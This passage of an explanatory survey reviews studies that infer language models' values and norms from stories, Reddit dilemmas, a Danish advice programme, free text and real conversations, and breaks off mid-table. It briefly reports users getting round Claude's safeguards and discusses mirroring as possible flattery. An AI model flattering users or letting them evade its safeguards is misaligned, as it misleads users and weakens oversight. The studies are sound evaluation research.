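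From the summary of a Dutch detective novel, one human reader concluded that even an old hand can make a mistake, another that some truths are better left unsaid, and a third that selflessness means a lot. GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of its 14 morals. Phi-3, one of the smaller models, repeatedly offered a lesson about kindness to strangers, which has little to do with the plot. A model may therefore repeat itself because it has settled on one sensible reading or because it has barely used the story.

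Wu and Piper converted each moral into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared the morals by calculating the cosine similarity between pairs, which is higher when two morals are closer in meaning.

| Pair of morals for the same story | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| A person and Gemini, same language | 0.47 |
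| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini in two different languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o in two different languages | 0.68 |

The morals given by GPT-4o and Gemini were slightly more similar to individual readers' morals (0.47) than those readers' morals were to each other (0.43). Wu and Piper take this as a sign that large models approximate the centre of human opinion, since an average is closer to most opinions than they are to one another. But the effect is modest. If every pair of human morals has a similarity of *s*, the average of many such morals has a similarity of √*s* to each of them. For *s* = 0.43, that is about 0.66, well above the models' 0.47.

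Both models' morals varied much less across languages than people's did. Wu and Piper interpret this as a possible lack of cultural sensitivity, but the human figures complicate that reading. Morals from two people who shared a language were only about 0.01 more similar than morals from two who didn't, so nearly all the human variation came from differences between individuals. Each model wrote just one moral per version of a story, so its 14 answers are more like one reader's responses to 14 translations than the responses of 14 different readers. Isolating the effect of culture would require collecting several morals from the same model in each language and checking whether they differ more between languages than within one.

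The prompt may also have narrowed the models' answers. It asked them to express values that are "important and widely accepted" in their culture, whereas people were asked only for the story's central lesson. This could help explain why the models' morals expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people's did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often. GPT-4o and Gemini labelled all the morals with Schwartz values and agreed on 85.3% of the labels, but they were also labelling their own morals.

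The human morals may also be skewed, because Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of them for looking too much like AI output. This could have made people and models seem less alike than they are, but the main differences remained when Wu and Piper put the discarded morals back.

In a further survey, readers compared pairs of morals for five of the stories. They strongly preferred morals written for the story they had just read, and slightly preferred those by people from their own country. But they consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, even when the human author came from their own country and had read the same story. Someone who reads only one moral cannot tell that the model would give much the same one in 13 other languages.

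## How are values inferred from dilemmas and open-ended conversations?

A model that infers norms from a story can name several without ranking them. It might write that the father in Chengdu should honour his parents and also that hard work is admirable. But if he asks whether to go to the New Year's Eve dinner or stay at the office, a clear answer has to put one consideration ahead of the other. Researchers use dilemmas because many such choices together can reveal an order of priority.

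### From choices to a ranking

Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas between family and work and sides with family in 75 of them. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also works for sports results, can turn such choices into a ranking. It gives each value *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

*P*(*i* over *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*s*ⱼ))

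If work has a score of 0, family needs a score of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Suppose the model also sides with work over adventure in 60 of 100 dilemmas. Adventure then scores about −0.41, and the formula predicts how often family should beat adventure:

exp(1.10) / (exp(1.10) + exp(−0.41)) ≈ 3 / (3 + 0.67) ≈ 0.82

With real data, researchers estimate all the scores together by finding the set that makes the observed choices most probable. They can then compare the scores' predictions with the choices to see whether a single ranking fits. If the model chose family over adventure in only 40 of 100 dilemmas, its preferences would be circular. The calculation would still produce scores, but no set of scores could reproduce those preferences.

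The scores also depend on which dilemmas the researcher collected. The formula counts every clash between family and work equally, whether the father would miss a dinner or a funeral. If family had more at stake in 75 of the 100 dilemmas, a model with no general preference that always sided with whoever had more at stake would still favour family 75% of the time.

### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

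On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, people describe real conflicts and other users judge who was at fault. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They chose this period because, as far as they could tell, it came after the models' training data. They tested seven models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku, PaLM 2 Bison, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma.

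Each model read the full post and chose one of the forum's five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. It also explained its verdict in a paragraph. Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated every prompt three times, or twice for GPT-4.

In one post, an 18-year-old with social anxiety asks her sibling to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her. The sibling refuses, saying she needs to face her fears. The highest-rated comment blamed the sibling, as did GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, Gemma blamed both, and Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared the sibling.

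GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku named the same two considerations, the sister's anxiety and the importance of facing fears, but ranked them in opposite orders. A researcher who asked only which norms were at stake could have missed this disagreement. Verdicts can also be crude. Claude Haiku's verdict puts the sister at fault under the forum's definition, even though its explanation describes her request as reasonable.

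Across all the posts, each model repeated its own verdicts fairly consistently, but the models often disagreed with one another. Individually, they differed substantially from the forum's users, but their combined verdicts came close to the users' consensus. Perhaps their separate leanings cancelled out. If so, the match is weak evidence about any one model's values.

To find out which considerations the models relied on, Sachdeva and van Nuenen trained six small classifiers on more than 300,000 other posts from the forum, which earlier researchers had labelled with six themes: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, obligations in relationships, and social norms. The classifiers then labelled the models' explanations, and these labels showed that some models invoked fairness or harm more readily than others. But the classifiers had learned from long narrative posts, and the explanations are short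 paragraphs of judgment. A model can also mention a theme only to set it aside, as Claude Haiku did with the sister's anxiety, so counting themes doesn't show how the model ranked them, which is what made the dilemma useful.

### A value hierarchy built from dilemmas

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took its value categories from the dilemmas themselves. It used 5,728 posts from four Reddit forums: women's advice (3,095), careers (1,760), friendship (484) and men's advice (389). An existing dataset had already reduced each post to two options, with the benefits and drawbacks of each.

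GPT-4o named the core value behind each option in one to four words. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, it named "fulfillment" and "stability". This produced 2,288 different values. Chen and colleagues then grouped values with similar meanings and had GPT-4o name each group, a procedure they borrowed from Anthropic's *Values in the Wild*.

Repeating these steps reduced the values to 175, then 33, then 4. "Perseverance in love", for instance, became part of "loyalty in relationship", then of "commitment", and finally of "benevolence and connection". The other three top-level values are "security and stability", "achievement and impact" and "exploration and growth".

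These four closely match the four broad groups into which Schwartz sorts his values, and Chen and colleagues count the match as support for their hierarchy. The support is weak, because they chose to stop at four groups and GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on text about Schwartz's theory.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose one option per dilemma, without explaining why. Instead of fitting Bradley-Terry scores, Chen and colleagues calculated a simpler win rate. *R*ᵢⱼ is the share of dilemmas between values *i* and *j* in which the model chose the option labelled *i*. The win rate of *i* is its average against the other three values:

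*R*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢⱼ + *R*ᵢₖ + *R*ᵢₗ) / 3

Every win for one value is a loss for another, so the four rates must average 50%. The approximate rates below are calculated from this average and the differences between rates that Chen and colleagues publish.

| Model | Benevolence and connection | Security and stability | Achievement and impact | Exploration and growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 51% | 51% | 55% |
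| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 41% | 48% | 55% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 52% | 53% | 58% |

Care came last of the four for every model, by a statistically significant margin. Growth had the highest rate, but its lead over achievement wasn't significant for any of the three models. The preference is also moderate, since the models chose connection in about two in five match-ups. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so order can explain little of the pattern.

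The models also favored growth over care in each forum, although DeepSeek's result in the men's forum could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). All three sided with security more often, and with growth less often, in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

Chen and colleagues worry that advice from such models could push many people towards self-development at the expense of their relationships. Their data can't yet support this, because the study didn't compare the models' choices with human choices on the same dilemmas. The posts may contain stronger cases for growth than for care. Somebody who asks a forum whether to keep a friend may have an unkind friend, and the option of staying loyal will often be labelled "benevolence". Advising that person to leave would lower the win rate for benevolence, even for a model that generally gives friendship a lot of weight. Varying the friend's behaviour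 while keeping the two options fixed would help separate the model's preference from the strength of the case.

GPT-4o was given the costs and benefits of each option when it named the values, but the models that chose between the options were given only the post and the options. A label may therefore reflect a benefit that played no part in the model's choice. Each option also received only one value, although an option such as staying in a small town could serve both stability and family.

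### Matching advice with a radio panel

Few people who ask for advice want an answer that only picks an option from a list. They may get a compromise, a warning, or several suggestions at once. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) used the Danish radio programme *Sara og Monopolet* to measure agreement between such answers. Since 2003, listeners have sent the programme personal dilemmas for a panel, usually of three guests, to discuss. Kostiuk and colleagues chose it over Reddit partly because the backgrounds of Reddit's users are unknown and Americans tend to dominate its forums.

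The team transcribed 347 episodes and extracted 3,023 dilemmas together with the panel's advice. In one dilemma, a man's wife rarely takes off her headphones, even when the family is together, and he wonders whether to accept this or set a limit. In early 2026, the team gave such dilemmas to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, two Mistral models and Odin Large, a model from a Danish company. Each prompt contained only the dilemma and a question such as "What should I do?", so nothing in it suggested that the model was being tested.

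To compare the answers, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, first breaks each one into solutions, meaning actions that the person could take, and marks each solution as advised or not advised. It rewrites negative advice as a positive action, so "Don't hide her headphones" becomes "hide her headphones" and is marked "not advised". Gemma 3 27B then compares every solution in the tested model's answer with every solution from the panel. Two solutions match if they involve the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people. Matching solutions agree if both sides advise the action or both advise against it, and conflict otherwise.

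Kostiuk and colleagues calculate two scores from these matches:

stated agreement = agreeing matches ÷ all solutions from both sides
explicit agreement = agreeing matches ÷ all matches

Suppose the panel offers the husband five solutions and a model offers four. Both advise him to tell his wife how he feels and to agree with her on times without headphones. The panel also advises him to join in with her podcasts, but the model advises against it. The remaining solutions have no match. With two agreeing matches and one conflicting match, stated agreement is 2/(5 + 4) = 2/9 ≈ 0.22 and explicit agreement is 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

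If both sides gave the same five solutions with the same marks, explicit agreement would be 5/5 = 1, but stated agreement would be only 5/(5 + 5) = 1/2, because the formula counts each shared solution once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. If each solution matches only one other, perfect agreement therefore averages 0.75 across the two scores, and doubling the numerator would raise the maximum for stated agreement from 0.5 to 1. The definition also allows one solution to match several, so a broad suggestion such as "talk to her" could count more than once.

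Stated agreement also penalises long answers. If a model offers eight solutions and agrees with four of the panel's eight, its score is 4/16 = 0.25. Adding eight suggestions that the panel never discussed lowers the score to 4/24 ≈ 0.17, even though the model still agrees with the same four.

This matters for the main result because Mistral Small 3.2, the model with the best average, tends to give shorter and vaguer advice than the large Mistral model.

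| Model | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 |

The three models in the middle are statistically tied, while the gaps above and below them are significant. Kostiuk and colleagues suggest that larger models share the panel's intentions but diverge in the details of longer answers. If so, the ranking partly measures how much a model writes. The average also doesn't show what kind of agreement a model achieved. A score of 0.568 could come from an explicit agreement of 0.95 and a stated agreement of 0.19, meaning the model rarely contradicts the panel but mostly suggests other things. It could also come from 0.70 and 0.44, which would mean more overlap and more open conflict.

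A high score would be better evidence of shared norms than of shared values. The matching step deliberately ignores reasons, so a panel and a model that both recommend headphone-free dinners count as agreeing fully, even if the panel is thinking of the children and the model's stated reason is the marriage. The norms also come from a particular group, since the guests are often public figures who may avoid controversial opinions on an entertainment show. The producers may also favour amusing dilemmas over typical ones.

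### Scoring values in free text

Dilemmas still require a researcher to choose the situations. Other methods look for values in whatever text a person or model has produced. Older programs did this by counting words, so they might score "money" as a sign of power even in a diary entry about picking up a coin in the street.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaces word counts with language models. Its method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, splits a long text into segments and has GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a set of "perceptions", which are short statements that each express a value and make sense on their own. An example is "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities". Perceptions resemble questionnaire items, except that they come from the text.

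An annotator model called ValueLlama, which Ye and colleagues trained from Llama 3 8B, then considers each perception alongside each value on a chosen list. It first estimates whether the value is relevant. If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the perception takes a side, the score is

*w* = *P*(support) − *P*(oppose)

Suppose three perceptions in a text are relevant to benevolence. ValueLlama gives them support probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, and opposition probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.80. Subtracting opposition from support gives scores of 0.88, 0.75 and −0.70. The text's score for benevolence is their average, 0.31, which excludes any perceptions irrelevant to benevolence.

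This average measures how favourably a text treats a value when the value comes up, but not how often it comes up. A model that mentions security once, with approval, can score higher on security than one that brings it up in every reply and occasionally argues against it. Yet bringing up a value unprompted seems like good evidence that a model prioritises it.

Ye and colleagues tested the individual steps on 200 questionnaire items for values that ValueLlama hadn't seen in training. The model judged relevance correctly in 90.0% of cases and support or opposition in 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. They then applied the whole method to 791 blogs. In 86.6% of cases, the score for a single perception pointed in the same direction as the blogger's overall score for that value.

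Comparison with an established word-counting tool was much less encouraging. For each of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, the two methods' scores correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09. Ye and colleagues accept that these correlations are weak but stress that they have the expected sign. With 791 blogs, however, a correlation below about 0.07 is hard to distinguish from chance. The correlations may be weak because the word counts make mistakes that the new method was meant to correct, but in that case agreement with the word counts can't be evidence that the new method works.

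Bloggers also usually write about their own lives. Ye and colleagues later scored 17 language models from their free text, where it is harder to tell whose values a sentence expresses. For example, an ambitious cover letter drafted by a model may reflect the applicant's ambition rather than the model's.

### Values in real conversations

Anthropic has the advantage of seeing what people actually ask its models. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed those that called mainly for facts, such as the capital of France, leaving 308,210 that required some judgment. Human reviewers checked a sample of these decisions and found 94% of them correct.

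Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values that the assistant expressed. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant helped users pursue their own values, introduced considerations that the user hadn't mentioned, or redirected a request. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role expresses "personal agency", while one that suggests learning new skills expresses "professional growth". Claude found at least one value in 98.6% of the conversations, with an average of four per conversation.

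Five of the 3,307 values made up nearly a quarter of all the labels: "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" (22.9%), "transparency" (17.4%), "clarity" (16.6%) and "thoroughness" (14.3%). Three quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04% of the labels. Some of these rare values, such as "dominance", helped Anthropic find conversations in which users may have got round the model's safeguards.

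These frequencies don't rank values the way choices in a dilemma do, because the annotator recorded which values were present but not which were sacrificed for others. "Professionalism" may be common because many people use Claude to write work emails. Anthropic found that "helpfulness", "transparency" and "thoroughness" varied least from one task to another, which makes them better candidates for lasting priorities. But they may describe how an assistant does its job more than what it would prioritize when two people's interests conflict.

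Disagreements between the assistant and the user may reveal the most about the assistant's values. Sonnet classified Claude as strongly or mildly supporting the user's values in 42.7% of conversations, reframing them in 6.6%, and strongly resisting them in 3.0%. Claude strongly resisted mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content. It was more likely to state an ethical principle openly in those cases than in ordinary conversations, where its values usually remained implicit.

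Huang and colleagues also looked for mirroring, where the user and the assistant expressed the same value. They found it in 20.1% of supportive exchanges but only 1.2% of strongly resistant ones, and they left open whether it reflects good service or flattery. The method makes some mirroring likely, because the annotator had to look first for the assistant's support for the user's values. A model that helps somebody write an "authentic" profile can receive the label "authenticity" just for doing what the user asked.

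### Differences between models and languages

Thousands of values are hard to compare across models. For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, researchers condensed the list by hand to 339 values and applied it to 309,815 new conversations. These were split evenly between Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and between the 20 languages people use most on Claude's website, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

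A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. The team then summarised which values tended to appear together as four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution (producing a polished, confident result). They controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that responses in a language wouldn't appear warm merely because its speakers asked for more personal advice.

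Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas more often. It expressed the most rigor in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English, and it leaned furthest towards candor in Dutch and towards execution in Indonesian. Anthropic points out that two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might form different impressions of its quality.

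The models also differed. On the deference-caution axis, Opus 4.7 sat 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 sat 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If the positions of conversations follow a bell curve with the same spread for both models, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in expressed values. A model's profile therefore describes a slight tendency across thousands of conversations and poorly predicts the values expressed in any one of them.

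Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences between languages. Training data may be scarcer in some languages or contain more professional writing, and Claude may be following each language's conversational customs. The controls also can't remove every difference between users. Two people with the same task and stated values may still write in different tones, and Claude may copy their tone. If Hindi speakers write more warmly, part of Claude's warmth in Hindi could come from matching the users' tone.

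### How the annotator model affects the results

All these studies except the one on Reddit quarrels used a large language model to interpret the text, and that model can share the leanings of the models under study. Anthropic used Claude to label Claude's conversations. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to name the values and then to choose between them. Kostiuk and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B decide which solutions matched, including its own, and Gemma came second.

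Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to see helpfulness because its training emphasises it, but they argue that it may also be better at recognising the principles behind another Claude's answers. Both could be true, in which case the shared background would make some labels more accurate and others more flattering.

The main safeguard in each study is a check by people.

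| Study | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | About 100 predicted themes | Good enough to proceed, with no error rate |
| Chen and colleagues | 800 value labels for options | Two of the authors both accepted 92% |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | 1,095 pairs of solutions | Errors in 4.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | Perceptions extracted from text | Met the criteria in over 85% of cases |
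| Huang and colleagues | Values extracted from conversations | Accurate in 98.8% of cases |

These figures make it unlikely that the annotators were inventing most of their labels. But accepting a label is easier than choosing one. A reviewer who sees "stability" beside the option of staying in a small town will probably agree, and might have agreed just as readily with "family". In Chen and colleagues' hierarchy, "stability" counts towards security and "family" towards benevolence, so the choice of label could change which value wins.

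Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test on a later step, the sorting of detailed values into four top-level groups. Two of the researchers independently sorted 458 of the values and agreed on 92.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.896. Where the two agreed, their answer matched the automatic grouping 96.7% of the time. This is strong evidence that "loyalty" belongs with benevolence, but it doesn't show whether loyalty was at stake in the original post.

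An overall accuracy rate is also a poor guide to the accuracy of rare labels. Suppose an assistant expresses "dominance" in one conversation out of 10,000, and the annotator wrongly reports it in one more. Half of the "dominance" labels are false, yet the accuracy across all labels hardly changes. Errors can also build up before labelling starts. Two Danish annotators checked 300 of the dilemmas that GPT-5 mini had extracted from the radio transcripts and found a problem in 74, most often a missing detail that could have changed their advice. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that they never compared their final scores with people's judgments of how well two answers agree.

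An annotator's bias distorts a comparison if it affects one side more than the other. If Claude reports warmth ten percentage points too often in every language, the differences between languages stay the same, but if it does so only in Hindi, perhaps because it mistakes ordinary politeness for warmth, it creates a false difference. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the annotator for the 2026 study was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models being compared. Anthropic reviewed its labels by hand and tested it on 800 conversations translated into eight languages.

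Translation is a sensible test because the labels should stay the same when only the language changes. But a translator may add the polite forms that Hindi normally uses, and the annotator could label these as warmth. Anthropic doesn't rule out some remaining bias. It is reassured that the profiles match how users and its own staff describe the models, but The Decoder objects that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions isn't an independent check. Annotator models from other companies could label the same conversations, and fluent speakers of each language could label a sample without seeing any model's labels. If the differences between languages persisted in both sets of labels, bias in Claude's labelling would be a much less likely explanation.

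## Do scenario results show what a model values?

Imagine a story about a wedding in a town where people take family honour seriously. A guest insults the groom's father, the groom says nothing, and his brothers stop speaking to him. A researcher asks a model which norm the story brings to mind, and it answers, "It is shameful to let an insult to your father go unanswered." People from the town confirm that this is their norm. The groom then asks the same model for advice, and it tells him he was right to keep the peace.

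The first answer describes the town and the second advises the groom, so they don't contradict each other. But a researcher who saw only the first might conclude that the model values honour.

### From naming a norm to acting on it

That conclusion assumes that if a model names a norm, it also recognises the norm, endorses it and would act on it. "Endorse" here means only that the model judges the norm right when asked, and "act on" means the model follows it in its own advice or choices.

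| Inference | How it could fail in the wedding story |
|---|---|
| The model names the norm, so it recognises it | The model infers the norm from the brothers' anger, and would name the same one in a town that admires restraint |
| It recognises the norm, so it endorses it | The model describes the town's norm correctly but judges that the groom was right to stay silent |
| It endorses the norm, so it would act on it | The model agrees that a son should defend his father, but advises silence because the guest was drunk and armed |

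If each inference held in 80% of the cases where the previous one did, all three would hold in about 51% of cases (0.8³). A model's failure to name a norm is also weak evidence that it hasn't learned the norm, as the NORMCRAFT experiments showed.

Studies that collect norms from stories, including the one on film plots, mostly provide evidence about naming. To test the other steps, researchers have to ask different questions about the same situation.

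### What people expect and what the model would do

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a guest at a meal in India is expected to wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. The team put 63 scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants said what they would do in the character's place and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. GPT-5.4-mini and five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the same two questions.

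On average, the models chose the personal preference 32.6% of the time when asked what they would do, but 15.3% of the time when asked which behaviour was expected. They often identified the norm as the expected behaviour and then said they would do something else.

People's answers showed no such uniform gap. Brazilians chose the preference more often for themselves (42.1%) than in their norm judgments (30.0%), while South Africans did the reverse (33.9% and 41.1%). Borah and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose the polite action even when they don't think anyone requires it.

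The averages don't show whether a model's two answers to the same scenario are related. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the agreement expected if the answers were unrelated.

| Model | Preference in own choice | Preference in norm judgment | Same answer to both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.6% | 9.7% | 88.1% | 79% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.8% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 48% |
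| DeepSeek 7B | 38.6% | 17.6% | 65.3% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4% | 9.7% | 65.9% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.6% | 8.5% | 53.4% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.4% | 3.4% | 85.2% | 86% |

Qwen gave the same answer to both questions 85.2% of the time, about as often as two unrelated answers would agree, because it nearly always followed the norm. It chose the preference 11.4% of the time on one question and 3.4% on the other, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.114 × 0.034 + 0.886 × 0.966 ≈ 0.86. The two preference rates add up to 14.8%, exactly the share of items on which its answers differed, so it never chose the preference in both answers to the same item. The same is true of Llama. For these two models and Mistral, a norm judgment did not help predict what the model would choose in that scenario.

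Some of this noise comes from the order of the options. When choosing for itself, OLMo followed the norm 42% of the time when that option came first and 88% of the time when it came second. Borah and colleagues tested both orders for the five open models. On average across the two orders, each model still chose the preference 5.5 to 33 points more often for itself than in its norm judgments, so option order alone does not explain the gap.

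We can't tell from the study why the models departed from the norm. A model that would start eating early might reject the rule about waiting for the host, or accept it but make an exception for hot food. To distinguish these, researchers would have to ask the model whether the rule is right.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

*Whose Norms?* asks about recognition and choice but not endorsement. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) includes endorsement. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud, and the wrongdoer is anyone from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. The study asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, three questions in separate prompts: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?" Each question had 432 prompts, which covered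 four levels of crime severity and four levels of closeness between the witness and the wrongdoer.

The models answered that reporting was right, and that they would do it, in more than 90% of cases on average. When asked whether people would report, they answered "yes" in only about half of the cases. When the burglar was the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that it was right to report him but that people wouldn't, because of loyalty and the fear of betraying a friend.

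This resembles the wedding story. The models could describe the pull of loyalty, and they mentioned it more as the relationship became closer, but loyalty had little effect on what they judged right or said they would do. Counting mentions of loyalty in the predictions would therefore give a researcher a poor idea of the models' own answers.

Models didn't always choose the action they judged right, either. The study also tested four variants of OLMo, an open model. Two of them judged reporting right in 77% and 84% of cases but answered that they would report in only 61% and 53%.

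The prompt's wording may explain part of the difference between the models' predictions and their decisions. In the prompt, "someone" witnesses the crime and the wrongdoer is "their" friend, but the question is "Do you report it?" A model that answers as itself has no friendship to lose. It also cannot call the police, so its "decision" is a statement about an imagined action. Researchers could test action by giving a model a tool for contacting the authorities and observing whether it uses the tool, although the model could still behave differently outside the test.

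It is also unclear how well the models predicted human behaviour. Their predictions correlated strongly with the judgments of four annotators on 80 cases, but the annotators judged whether each case *should* be reported, while the models predicted whether people *do* report it. The two could correlate because both depend on the severity of the crime and the closeness of the relationship, even if the predictions were inaccurate. The study acknowledges that its results don't show how closely the predictions match real behaviour.

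### Recognising norms is partly a skill

If naming norms depends on knowledge, a better-informed model should name them better, whatever it values. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of norms in the United States. The study combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. 555 Americans had rated how appropriate the behaviour was in these scenarios from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per scenario. The models had to predict each scenario's average rating.

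GPT-4.5's predictions differed from the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. With predictions rounded to whole numbers, as people's ratings were, GPT-4.5 still did better than 99.6% of participants. The figures were 98.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97.8% for GPT-5 and 96.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The comparison favours the models because they predicted the average while people gave their own opinions. The average rating for kissing at the movies was 4.57. Someone who knew the average but saw little wrong with the kissing might answer 8, which the study would count as an error of 3.43. Strimling and colleagues argue that people's ratings of appropriateness largely report their sense of a shared standard, but accept that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

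Even so, these models clearly know a lot about everyday American norms, though their mistakes show gaps in that knowledge. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but people gave it 6.43, probably because they thought of hymns and scripture. Different models' errors were positively correlated (between 0.29 and 0.60), so agreement between several models isn't strong evidence that they have understood a norm correctly.

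If a new model identifies the norms in stories more accurately than its predecessor, it may know more about norms but have the same values.

### Does a generic norm reveal a bias?

Knowing American norms doesn't guarantee knowing how norms differ between countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested four models on 150 scenarios that more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated. For each scenario, they compared the spread of a model's estimates across societies with the spread of the survey averages:

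compression = standard deviation of the estimates ÷ standard deviation of the survey averages

A value of 1 means that the model's estimates varied as much as the survey results. A second measure, the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, shows whether the model correctly identified where people found the behaviour more or less acceptable.

| Model | Compression | Average correlation |
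|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The models estimated less than half the measured variation, and for many scenarios their estimates poorly reflected which societies were stricter. They did better on some behaviours than others, with GPT-5's correlation averaging 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar.

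The survey is an imperfect benchmark because its samples weren't nationally representative, and on average 70% of the respondents were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its correlations.

The low compression values are easy to mistake for a preference for sameness. A forecaster who knows little about each society should keep the estimates close together, because large guesses in the wrong direction are costly. If estimates correlate with the real values at *r*, the squared error is smallest when

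spread of the estimates = *r* × real spread

For GPT-5, *r* was about 0.27, so its best compression would also have been about 0.27, but its actual compression was 0.49. The comparison is rough because these are averages over many scenarios, but all four models spread their estimates more than their *r* values justified. This suggests that the main problem is that their estimates don't match the pattern of differences well. Simply making the estimates more varied would make them less accurate.

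GPT-4o's film norms were slightly less culture-specific than people's. This doesn't show that GPT-4o values having the same rules in every culture, because generic norms may come from ignorance or caution. A model that can't reliably tell one country's customs from another's is more likely to be right if it writes "It is wrong to neglect your family", which is true almost anywhere.

A model may also contain knowledge that the prompt doesn't elicit. Eriksson and colleagues found that using local languages in 16 societies removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. They can't tell how much of the remainder comes from missing knowledge and how much from prompts that failed to elicit it.

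The models did, however, have a cultural default. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The actual American ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th closest, so the default resembled the models' estimates of American ratings more than the actual ones.

A researcher could test whether a generic norm reflects this default by asking people in many countries to rate it. If they all accept it, the norm is vague but not distinctively American. The case for bias is stronger if mainly Americans accept it. Either way, the result concerns what the model treats as normal, which may differ from what it would recommend.

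### Are scenario results steadier than survey results?

Survey answers can change with the wording and format of a question. Format can also affect answers about detailed situations, at least when small models choose between two options. In *Whose Norms?*, the order of the options affected their choices.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their method, CFProbe, uses 12 pairs of opposing Schwartz values, such as power and universalism. It places each pair in a public, a professional and a personal conflict, which gives 36 templates. GPT-4o turned each template into five questions for every version of the prompt, then scored how strongly the models' replies expressed a value, from 1 to 6. The team centred the scores, so a positive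 shift means a value gained importance relative to the others.

They first compared a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire with the conflicts. Then they added pressure to the conflicts by telling the model that delay would cause a systemic failure and that it had to choose one value and sacrifice the other.

| Value | From questionnaire to conflict | From conflict to conflict under pressure |
|---|---|---|
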